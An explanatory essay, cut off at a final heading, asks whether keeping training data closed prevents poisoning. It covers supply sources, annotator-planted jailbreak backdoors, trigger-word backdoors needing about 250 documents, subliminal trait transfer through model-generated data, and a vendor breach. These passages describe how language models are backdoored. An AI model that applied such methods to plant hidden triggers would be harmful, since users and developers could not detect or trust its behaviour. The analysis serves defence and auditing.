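# Do closed training datasets make data poisoning infeasible in practice?

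## The claim that closed data prevents poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Many companies that build such models keep their training data private. Some researchers and practitioners conclude that outsiders cannot poison this data, since they can hardly tamper with a dataset they have never seen and cannot open. Whether this holds for a particular model depends mostly on who supplies its data and how few poisoned examples would be enough to change its behavior.

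Suppose a company sells access to a language model, and customers can only type questions and read answers. The company's engineers gathered billions of web pages with a crawler (a program that visits pages and saves their text), paid contractors to write sample answers, and kept some customer conversations for the next version. People outside the company wrote almost all of this text, but it is a closed dataset, meaning training data that outsiders can neither download nor inspect.

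### How a model learns, and what poisoning changes

A model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program shows the model examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the model's error. An image classifier trains on labelled pictures, and a language model trains on text in which it has to predict each next word. The model's resulting behaviour comes from regularities in the examples, including any that somebody put there on purpose.

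Language models are trained in stages, and different people can influence the data at each stage. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference tuning on people's judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning from scores on the model's own attempts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that pretraining data comes from the public web, where adversaries can easily manipulate it, while fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, and an adversary could in principle become one. They add that researchers know much less about how practical it is to poison data by working as a contractor.

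*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their intended effect. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse in general. A targeted attack makes it fail only on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In the classic demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit. Backdoors worry defenders most because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to use the trigger, so a company can test it at length, find nothing wrong, and release it.

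Security researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to make the system useless, make it wrong in chosen cases, or extract private information. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowledge, which is what the attacker has access to, from capability, which is what the attacker can alter. Knowledge can include the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs the model will later receive. Keeping a dataset closed plainly reduces the attacker's knowledge, but there is dispute over whether it also limits capability.

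### Reading the data and writing to it

An attacker needs write access to poison a training dataset, meaning the ability to get an example into it, either directly or through a source the company collects from. Keeping the dataset secret removes only read access, the ability to see the data.

Someone who cannot read a training dataset may still be able to add to it. People sometimes confuse the two kinds of access because on an ordinary computer, whoever cannot open a folder usually cannot save to it either. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example that goes back to work on spam filters in 2008. A firm wants to cut a rival off from a customer, so it floods the customer's mailbox with junk mail containing the rival's name. The spam filter, which learns from that mailbox, comes to associate the name with spam and discards the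 rival's genuine offers. The attacking firm has read none of the messages in the private mailbox and knows nothing about the filter's settings, but it has write access to the training data because the filter learns from incoming email.

A public dataset can also be hard to change. Anyone can download it, but no stranger can alter the copy already on a laboratory's disk. A closed dataset can still be easy to add to, so a buyer can't tell from the word "closed" alone how easily outsiders can tamper with a company's data.

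An attacker who can add data to a closed training set can also use that access to extract other people's data from it, which weakens the secrecy that a company relies on to prevent poisoning. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who adds a small amount of data once and afterwards only queries the finished model. In one experiment, adding 64 sentences to WikiText, a body of text for training language models, cut the median number of guesses needed to recover a secret six-digit number in the same corpus from 9,018 to 230. The attack recovers one particular secret whose format the attacker already knows, not the whole dataset.

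### The argument for closed data

None of this refutes the claim that closed data protects a model. In its strongest form the argument rests on four premises:

1. An attacker must know the training data in order to poison it effectively.
2. An attacker must be able to change the training data.
3. An attacker must change a sizeable share of it.
4. The company vets what it takes in and would discard poisoned material.

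A company that keeps its data closed hides the data and controls the machines that store it. If the premises are right, an outsider cannot design a good attack or easily deliver one, would have to deliver an enormous amount of poisoned data, and would lose much of it to the filters. The argument is stronger than it may look because the attacker has to get past each of these obstacles in turn. A defender of closed data can admit that outsiders write to the web and still maintain that none of them can write enough to poison a model.

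The claim about knowledge has a mathematical basis. Cinà and colleagues set out the standard formulation of an optimal attack as two nested problems, where D is the clean training data and P is the attacker's additions. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters that minimise the error on D and P together. The outer problem is to choose P so that the resulting parameters do the most damage on some separate set of inputs. Because D appears in the inner problem, an attacker who has never seen D cannot solve the whole problem exactly. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved, for one statistical method, that attackers who know only the general distribution of the data are weaker than attackers who see the actual examples. They call this "a new motive for privacy".

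In their model, though, an attacker who cannot see the training data can still add poisoned points to it. Evidence that blind attacks fail, or need far more examples than informed ones, would support the premise about knowledge, while evidence that attackers do about as well with substitute data from public sources, or with no data at all, would weaken it. The answer may well differ by type of attack. For example, an attacker can create a backdoor with a fixed trigger without solving the nested problem, by repeatedly pairing a chosen phrase or sticker with the desired response.

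Poisoning a dataset requires changing it, almost by definition. The weak point is the inference that outsiders who cannot open the dataset also cannot change it. Records showing that all the data came from the company's own staff or instruments would support that inference, though they would not rule out changes by insiders. The inference fails if the public can post to even one important source, however well the company guards the finished files.

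The premise about share implies that larger datasets are harder to poison, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. The largest model they trained from scratch learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens of planted text for that model. Commercial models can be larger still. Growing datasets make outsiders weaker if success depends on the poison share, meaning the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, but not if it depends on the poison count, meaning the number of poisoned examples.

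Nobody can vet a pretraining dataset by reading every item. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe that growing data requirements force practitioners to automate and outsource the curation of training data, and that the lack of trustworthy human supervision exposes them to manipulation. Software filters may still keep out planted text. The relevant measure is the inclusion probability, the chance that an item placed in an outside source ends up in the final training data. The premise would gain support if this probability were close to zero for planted text, and lose support if it were about the same as for ordinary text from the same source.

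Whether filtering prevents poisoning depends on how many poisoned examples the attack needs. If it needs only a few hundred, a filter that discards 99% of planted items forces the attacker to plant tens of thousands, which is inconvenient but may be feasible. The same filter would probably stop an attack that needs millions.

### Whether published attacks assume too much

Defenders of closed data can also cite criticism from within the research field. Cinà and colleagues list "unrealistic threat models" as the first of two main challenges holding back research on poisoning attacks. They complain that many papers assume powers that few attackers have, so the papers don't show how well the attacks would work on production systems.

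The survey's clearest examples concern how much of the training data the attacker controls. In studies by Feng and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues, the attacker controls almost the entire training set and uses it to severely reduce the model's accuracy. The survey calls success under those conditions "not quite surprising". Such results are of little use to a company whose own employees produced most of its data.

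They also object to studies that assume the attacker knows exactly which images the system will see. In some targeted attacks, researchers tune the poison on the same images they later use to measure success. Such an attack may fail on a slightly different photograph of the same object, and in the physical world an attacker cannot know the light or camera angle in advance. The survey found that only a few backdoor studies had tested their triggers under such conditions.

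The other main challenge on their list is the amount of computation required. The usual gradient-based methods for solving the nested problem invert a matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Cinà and colleagues considered that too demanding for models with millions of parameters, and today's language models have billions. Faster methods exist, but one of the best known, which disguises poisoned images so that the network represents them like the target image, stops working when the victim retrains the whole network instead of only its last layer.

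These are good criticisms, and Grosse and colleagues later reached a similar verdict after questioning people who build AI systems. They are a reason not to treat every published success as a threat to a commercial model, but they are much weaker evidence that a closed dataset is safe. The survey covers mainly image classifiers, and it counts anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison, which is reasonable for a collection of labelled photographs but absurd for a crawl of the web. Cinà and colleagues also call attacks that need only a small fraction of the data realistic and "viable against real production systems", and they urge researchers to study such attacks with an attacker who knows little about the target. Their shorter article adds that the sticker attack on traffic signs requires virtually no knowledge of the target model. The criticism is therefore a reason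 to trust the experiments in which the attacker doesn't know the data and controls very little of it.

### Where the data comes from

Keeping a training dataset secret does not remove poison that outsiders introduced before the company collected the data. Companies take text from the web, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to a developer's data, code or model but posts comments on pages that a crawler may visit. Companies also train on data from their users. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which outside contributors could supply harmful examples, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from the people who talked to it, learned offensive statements from them. When a company records what its products encounter in use,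 such as files, camera images or logs of actions, other people partly decide what the recordings contain.

Closed data may prevent poisoning, though how likely this is will differ from company to company. A company's filters may remove an attacker's comment, its engineers may never train on conversations with users, and its cameras may record only inside its own warehouse.

### Training data and retrieved text

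A chatbot may repeat a false claim about a product the day after someone publishes it on a web page. This common kind of evidence should be set aside because it usually has a simpler explanation than poisoning.

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a store of documents while the chatbot is answering and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. A page planted by an attacker can change that input, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the page disappears or the search stops returning it, later answers no longer draw on it. Poisoned training examples do change the parameters, so deleting the source page afterwards doesn't undo the change, and the company has to retrain or otherwise repair the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines poisoning as an attack on the training or fine-tuning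 phase.

Text planted in retrieved documents can do serious harm, but it doesn't show whether closed datasets prevent poisoning, because the attack never touches the training data. Dates can often distinguish a retrieval attack from training-data poisoning, since a model that finished training in March could not have learned from a page published in June. Another test is to repeat the question in a new conversation with search and stored documents turned off. If the model still makes the false claim, the claim is probably stored in its parameters, though an honest mistake repeated on many websites would produce the same result.

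Text planted on a page that a chatbot's search tool retrieves today can later become training data. A crawler may collect the same page for next year's model, or the company may store conversations, including the retrieved passages, and train on them.

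## Finding out who can add to a closed dataset

A buyer can start judging whether outsiders could poison a particular model by listing every source it learned from. For each source, the buyer needs to know who can write to it, who reviews what they write, how predictably an item placed there ends up in the training data, and how soon it then affects the model. The table gives the answers to generally expect for six common sources, which a buyer should replace with whatever the company can document about its own data.

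| Data source | Who can write to it | Who reviews it | How predictable inclusion is | How soon it affects the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can post on a page that the crawler visits, and whoever runs the site | Mostly software filters, plus moderators on some sites | Low for a single page, higher for someone who posts on many | At the next pretraining run, often months later |
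| Licensed data | The seller, its authors and, for a forum or review site, its members | The seller's editors or moderators; the buyer may check samples | High once the contract names the collection | At the next training run that uses the purchase |
| Paid labelling | Annotators, their supervisors, and anyone who controls the vendor's systems | The vendor's quality checks and the buyer's spot checks | High, since the company buys the labels to train on them | At the next post-training run, often within weeks |
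| User data | Any customer, and anyone who can open an account | Mostly software filters | High if the product learns automatically, low if the company samples a few conversations | From minutes to months, depending on how often the company updates the model |
| Model-generated data | Whoever shaped the generating model, its instructions or its source documents | Automatic checks, often by another model | High for a batch of data, uncertain for any one trait of the generating model | At the next training run that uses the batch |
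| Bought-in base model | The model's developer, and everyone who could write to the developer's data | The developer; the buyer can test behaviour but rarely sees the data | Certain, because the buyer takes over all the parameters | Immediately |

The first column takes the most work, because the firm that delivers the data often didn't write it. A developer may license a discussion forum's archive from a respectable company, but the forum's members wrote the posts, and anyone can join. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) give two older examples in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Google trained its word-prediction models on data from Android phones. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker with a few Reddit accounts or phones could easily have put data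 into either training set.

Predictability matters because an attacker has to spend effort before knowing whether the model will be trained on the poisoned data. A stranger who posts a comment can't tell whether a crawler will visit the page or whether a filter will drop the comment, while an annotator can be fairly sure the company will train on the labels it is paying for. Speed matters too, because if new data changes the model within hours, reviewers have little time to look at it, and an attacker can see what worked and try again.

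The easier a source is to write to, the less sure an attacker can usually be that their data will be used for training, which is somewhat reassuring for a company with closed data. Anyone can publish on the web, but the company may not collect or keep what they publish. Annotators can expect their work to be used, but there are fewer of them, and they have contracts and supervisors. The exception is a product that learns automatically from its users, where a stranger may be able to add data easily and be almost certain it will be used.

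### How much closed data comes from public sources

Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. They found respondents through social media, online communities for machine-learning engineers and their own contacts, and asked anyone with several projects to answer for only one. About half the respondents (51.7%) had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees.

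Most respondents (71.6%) said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. The others either had data under access control, an intermediate option in the questionnaire, or didn't answer.

The 71.6% amount to about 194 people, and Grosse and colleagues also report how much of this group's training data came from public sources such as the internet. Nearly half (47.1%) used no public data, while 7.4% drew between half and three quarters of their data from public sources and 10% drew more than three quarters. The reported bands from 1% upwards add up to about 42%, so roughly two in five of these closed datasets contained a measurable share of material from places where outsiders may have been able to write.

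These figures can overstate or understate how many companies use data that outsiders can add to. A public source isn't always open to everyone (a national statistics office publishes its tables but doesn't let visitors edit them), and no single attacker controls all the public text in a dataset. Grosse and colleagues also had no information on the quality checks that companies apply to public data. But the 47.1% who used no public data may still have used paid annotators, customer records or purchased collections, all of which give people outside the company a way to add data. The question about public sources covers only part of the table above.

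The survey supports the complaint that published attacks assume too much. Of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Among 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered 10–30% and 12 altered less than 10%. Yet only about 11% of respondents used datasets with 10–30% public data, the rarest kind in the survey. Most used either very little public data or a great deal. The 11% figure is an estimate because the survey's answer options didn't match those ranges and left a gap between 15% and 25%.

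An attacker who has to alter a fifth of the data would therefore fail against many of these companies, even if every public source were open to tampering. But an attack may need far fewer documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 were enough, and 1% of a dataset of one million documents is 10,000. A respondent who truthfully reported less than 1% public data could still have left room for an attack of that size.

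The survey also predates current practice with language models. The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Of those who responded, 53% described inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features (measured values, such as columns in a table), and many of them were probably predicting something from business records. A company that pretrains a large language model on the web belongs in the survey's top band, regardless of the average answer. The answers are self-reported and come mostly from Europe and North America, and the researchers told respondents that educated guesses were acceptable.

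One finding gives some support to defenders of closed data. Respondents tended to use less public training data if their company's AI projects were more mature (a correlation of −0.24) or if they knew more about AI (−0.23). Both correlations were weak, and knowledge of security made no measurable difference. Companies may have avoided public data because it was messy and gained better protection against poisoning as a side effect.

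### Annotators

The annotators who write and compare sample answers for a language model are often outsiders. They can add to its training data because the company developing the model hired them, directly or through a vendor.

The classic study of dishonest annotators is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then practises on many prompts and learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated annotators who behaved honestly most of the time but preferred the harmful answer whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They did this by altering some entries in a public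 dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, reduced the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall, even with 10% of the comparisons altered. Altering the comparisons that contained the most harmful answers was barely more effective than altering random ones, which suggests that a dishonest annotator wouldn't need to see the whole dataset.

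Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, Rando and Tramèr found that the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. This is because annotators have no influence on the second step, in which the language model produces new answers and only the reward model scores them. The attacker needed less poisoned data when the models made more passes over the data or when the attack targeted only one harmful topic.

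Corrupting five percent of the data would be hard for one annotator. If 200 annotators did equal amounts of work, ten would have to cooperate. A vendor's manager, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, could do it more easily by changing the work of many annotators at once. A company that buys a small batch of labels on a specialised topic may also depend on very few people.

In the Anthropic dataset used for the simulation, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, so a dishonest annotator could both insert the trigger and reward the harmful response. A company can give these tasks to different people, which Rando and Tramèr note would make the process more robust.

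These results date from 2023 and apply to annotators who rank answers. Those who write sample answers may have more influence, since the model imitates their text directly. Rando and Tramèr cite earlier work by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples at this stage of training changed the model's behaviour, though only towards particular subjects. It therefore matters for an audit whether a vendor's staff write answers or only compare them.

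### Base models from other companies

Few companies train a large model from scratch. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned a third-party model on their own data, while only 24.3% used no third-party models. For those who fine-tuned, the private dataset is the last part of the model's training data and usually by far the smallest.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure and supplies the finished model. A downloaded base model can carry either kind of poisoning. An honest developer may have trained it on poisoned web pages, or a malicious developer may have built in a backdoor before publishing it. The malicious developer needs no access to the user's dataset, so keeping that dataset closed does not prevent the attack.

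A defect in a popular base model also spreads widely. According to the review, the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, had over 250 million downloads combined. A company that fine-tunes one of these on clean internal documents still depends on the base model's training data, which it has never seen. Later fine-tuning may weaken or erase a backdoor, but the company can't assume that it will.

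Many developers publish a model's parameters but keep its training data closed. This may make the model harder to poison, but it also prevents buyers from inspecting the data. They can only test how the model behaves, which is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A buyer should therefore also ask for a version of the table that covers the base model's web data, annotators and any earlier model it was built from.

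### Data written by other models

Companies increasingly use one model to produce training data for another. In distillation, for instance, a "student" model is trained to imitate a "teacher". The obvious precaution is to filter the teacher's output for anything unwanted before training the student on it.

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this precaution can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on them. When they ask the student model for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, although nothing in the numbers referred to cats.

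Cloud and colleagues analysed this result mathematically, assuming that teacher and student started from the same initial parameters. Under suitable conditions, a training step that makes such a student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models with independent starting points. If transfer strictly required shared initial parameters, a company could avoid the problem by using a teacher unrelated to its student.

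Two papers from 2026 disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues argue that it is an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained student. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

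Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they fine-tuned whole models. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data and architectures, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, though it helps a lot. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. With identical base models, 97% of students were affected, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% were affected and the typical rise was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer is weaker between different models because much of the signal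 consists of components specific to one model, which another model picks up less reliably.

Tang and colleagues mostly used models with only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current commercial standards, and the traits they studied were mainly a fondness for some animal. This is weak evidence that an attack would be practical. An outsider would first have to influence the teacher model or sell the company data from a compromised model. The second route is plausible because a data vendor and its customer may well use the same popular base model, and transfer is strongest when they do.

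Reviewers would have trouble spotting such data by reading it. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared, and in the smaller models this preserved 40–92% of the transfer. A statistical comparison with an unbiased model's output might reveal such a pattern, but no individual sequence would look odd. In another version of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word, so there is no teacher-written text to check. With this method, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A company that wants to vet model-generated data therefore has to know which model produced it and what that model learned from.

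### Staff, software and data vendors

Employees who choose sources, write filters or run training jobs can change the data as part of their work. They can usually read it too, so keeping it from the public doesn't hinder them. Logging every change and requiring a second person to approve it would limit what one employee could do, but a company could apply the same controls to a public dataset. Grosse and colleagues asked only about access by third parties, so their 71.6% figure doesn't measure how many people inside each company could alter the files.

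An intruder can get an employee's access by stealing a password or digital key. Outside software makes this easier, and 88.8% of respondents in the survey built their models partly with open-source code. In spring 2026, such an attack reached one of the main suppliers of training data.

The supplier was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce data for AI companies. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports that the hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the systems where it ran. Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack.

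The theft is less certain than the breach. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors at work. Nolan reports that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about these claims. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, says it is unclear how much of the material was annotated data rather than personal details and other records. He adds that the asking price was allegedly $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day. If the claims are true, anyone with $1 million could have bought access to data that several laboratories had paid to keep private.

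The customers worried at least as much about their methods being exposed. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have revealed how several AI companies select data, instruct annotators and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026). By July, Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

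None of these accounts reports that the intruders changed any training data. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests that the hack could have compromised data integrity, but gives no evidence. Copying files takes only read access, but to poison a customer's model, the intruders would have needed write access and would have had to change the data before the customer collected it. The Mercor breach is good evidence that closed data can leak through a vendor, but it provides no evidence that anyone has poisoned a model that way.

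Theft can still help a later attacker. The security firm Halborn argues that knowing how OpenAI collects its training data could make poisoning more effective. This is opinion, but it is plausible, since an attacker could learn from instructions to annotators what kind of work will pass review. Stolen credentials are a more direct danger, because a key that lets an intruder download a folder may also allow uploads to it, depending on how the vendor set up its accounts.

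Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in October 2026 somebody distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM, using a key that the project had accidentally exposed in May and failed to revoke. Users downloaded the package roughly 49,000 times in the approximately two hours it was available. Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use.

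That attacker seems to have been looking for AI models to use rather than data to alter, but companies also keep training data in cloud accounts of this kind. Even if a vendor says it has contained such a break-in, its data may still have been altered. To check, a customer needs a record of every change to the files it received, or an earlier copy to compare them with.

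## What an attacker loses by not seeing the data

How much an attacker needs to see of a closed dataset depends on the kind of attack. Someone who can add examples to the dataset still has to decide what to put in them, and defenders of closed data argue that nobody can choose well without seeing the rest of the data. Writing the attack as an optimisation problem shows where the attacker uses knowledge of the data.

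### Poisoning as a two-level problem

As before, D is the clean training data and P the attacker's additions. The model's parameters are w, L(X, w) is the average error that a model with parameters w makes on a set of examples X, and V is a set of inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail. In essence, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the two nested problems like this:

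```
choose P to maximise    L(V, w*)
where w* minimises      L(D ∪ P, w)
```

The lower line is ordinary training, and the upper line is the attacker's score. The attacker has to choose the poisoned data before training and predict how it will affect the trained model. For a targeted attack, V contains only the few chosen inputs, and for a backdoor it contains inputs with the trigger.

The attacker improves a planted example by calculating how a slight change to it would change the score. By the chain rule, this is the product of how the error on V changes with the parameters and how the trained parameters change with the planted example. Calculating either factor requires the model. The second also requires D, because training fits the parameters to the clean examples too, which counteracts the effect of the planted ones.

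A toy case gives a feel for what ignorance of D costs. Suppose a model learns nothing but the average of 99 numbers, which is 50, and an attacker may add one number to move the average to 60. An attacker who has seen the data adds 1,050 and hits the target exactly. One who has seen only similar data, and believes the average is 51, adds 951 and moves it to 59. That is a small loss. A wrong guess about the size of the dataset would hurt more, since among 999 numbers the same 1,050 would move the average only to 51. (Language models don't learn by averaging, and larger datasets may not dilute poison in this way.)

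The attacker also has to know what the target input looks like, but closed training data doesn't hide this. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify a particular person can photograph that person without knowing anything about the company's training data.

### Stand-in data and stand-in models

An attacker who can't see the training data D can use similar data instead. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) formulate the two-level problem for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but not D. The attacker collects data from comparable sources, trains a substitute model on part of it together with the poison, and uses the rest to measure the damage. The attacker then plants the resulting examples and relies on them having the same effect on the real model, which researchers call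 transfer.

How well an attacker can substitute other data for the training set depends on what the company trains on. Web text has good substitutes because anyone can download a large public crawl of the same web, but there may be none for a hospital's scans or a factory's sensor logs.

Poisoned data designed against one small classifier often works against another. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the attacker trains stand-in models on data from the same distribution as the target's and never queries the target. Such attacks often succeed if the stand-in is similar enough to the target.

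*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) examines what makes a stand-in model good enough for designing poison. The researchers poisoned classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines by adding up to 125 poisoned images to 500 clean ones. Poison generally transferred best from a stand-in about as complex as the target. In some pairings it did more damage than poison designed with full knowledge of the target, because a smoother stand-in can lead the search for poison to a better solution. But neural networks held up well against poison designed on simple linear models. The researchers suggest that a network with enough capacity can fit a few odd examples without changing its answers on other inputs.

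Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried to lower the overall accuracy of classifiers for all ten digits, using poison equal to 3% of the training data. Poison designed on a convolutional network, a standard type of model for images, lowered that network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Poison designed on logistic regression, a much simpler method, lowered it by only 0.27 points. The attacker lost nothing in the opposite direction. Poison designed on the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 points for poison designed on logistic regression itself.

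The more important point may be that these effects are small. Even an attacker who knew both the data and the model reduced the convolutional network's accuracy only from 99.13% to 98.02%. The best result on a larger network, trained on colour photographs, was a drop from 94.95% to 89.41%. An outsider would find it hard to reduce a neural network's overall accuracy even if the data and model were not secret.

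These experiments leave open how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker knows the data only roughly. Lu and colleagues hid the model from the attacker but not the training data, and the fairness experiments gave the attacker data from the same distribution as the training data. A real outsider may only have data that matches less closely. Deng and colleagues proved that attackers who see the actual examples are stronger, so the loss can be real for at least one statistical method.

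### The 2021 benchmark

Attacks on one chosen input depended heavily on details of the victim's training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran four well-known attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those of the original papers, with 100 trials each. The attacks' success rates ranged from 69% to 92%. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time.

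The most successful attack was feature collision, the image-disguising method mentioned earlier. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common training procedure and randomly flipped and cropped its images. The rate for a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%. Just mirroring the target photograph reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different design from the one the attacker used to make the poison.

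Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a standard test in which the victim fine-tunes the last layer of a pretrained network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network and in 8.5% against networks the attacker had not seen. On a second set of images, the rates were 100% and 10.5%.

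It is tempting to read this as a tenfold reward for keeping data closed, but the attacker was missing the network, not the data. The formula for feature collision makes the difference plain. The attacker looks for an image x that minimises

```
‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²
```

where f is the network's internal representation, t is the target image, b is the harmless image that the poison should resemble, and β sets how much the resemblance counts. The company's other training images appear nowhere in it. A company that downloads a public base model and trains only its last layer on closed data has therefore hidden something this attacker didn't need and left f in public view. Nearly half the respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned somebody else's model, though the survey doesn't show how many of them retrained only the last layer.

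Companies that train their own networks from scratch and keep them private are less vulnerable to poisoning. In the benchmark's test of this case, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. Its poisoned images push the network's parameters in the direction the attacker wants during training.

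The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because it covers small image classifiers and attacks that must hide the poison from a person checking the labels. Nobody checks a web crawl that way, so someone attacking a language model can plant the desired text openly.

### Attacks that only repeat an association

Suppose an attacker plants documents in which gibberish repeatedly follows an invented word. Each document makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after that word. The clean data doesn't contain the word, so nothing in it counteracts this, whatever else it contains. The attacker needs to know only that the word is rare, and can ensure that by inventing it. Souly and colleagues used this kind of attack when they found that 250 documents were enough.

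Changing a model's output about a familiar subject should be harder, because the clean data already covers the subject and may contradict the poison, but Graf and colleagues got a clear effect with text they had written by hand. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts favouring one side. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data repeatedly and used the other 20 to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer than to the same answer with the names swapped.

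A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's side in 52.5% of cases. The figure rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Later fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect. The researchers put the poison straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether such text would get there. It does show that the attacker didn't need to fit the sentences to the rest of the data.

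Keeping the training data secret does little to hinder an attacker who wants a backdoor with an invented trigger. It somewhat hinders one who wants to shift opinions on a familiar subject, since that attacker has to guess how much contrary text the data contains. It most hinders an attacker who wants to flip one chosen prediction, but only if the company hides its network too. Closed data may also make poisoning slightly easier to detect by pushing attackers towards crude methods. Cinà and colleagues note that preset triggers take less computation than optimised poison but may work less well and be easier to spot.

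### Whether the data stays secret

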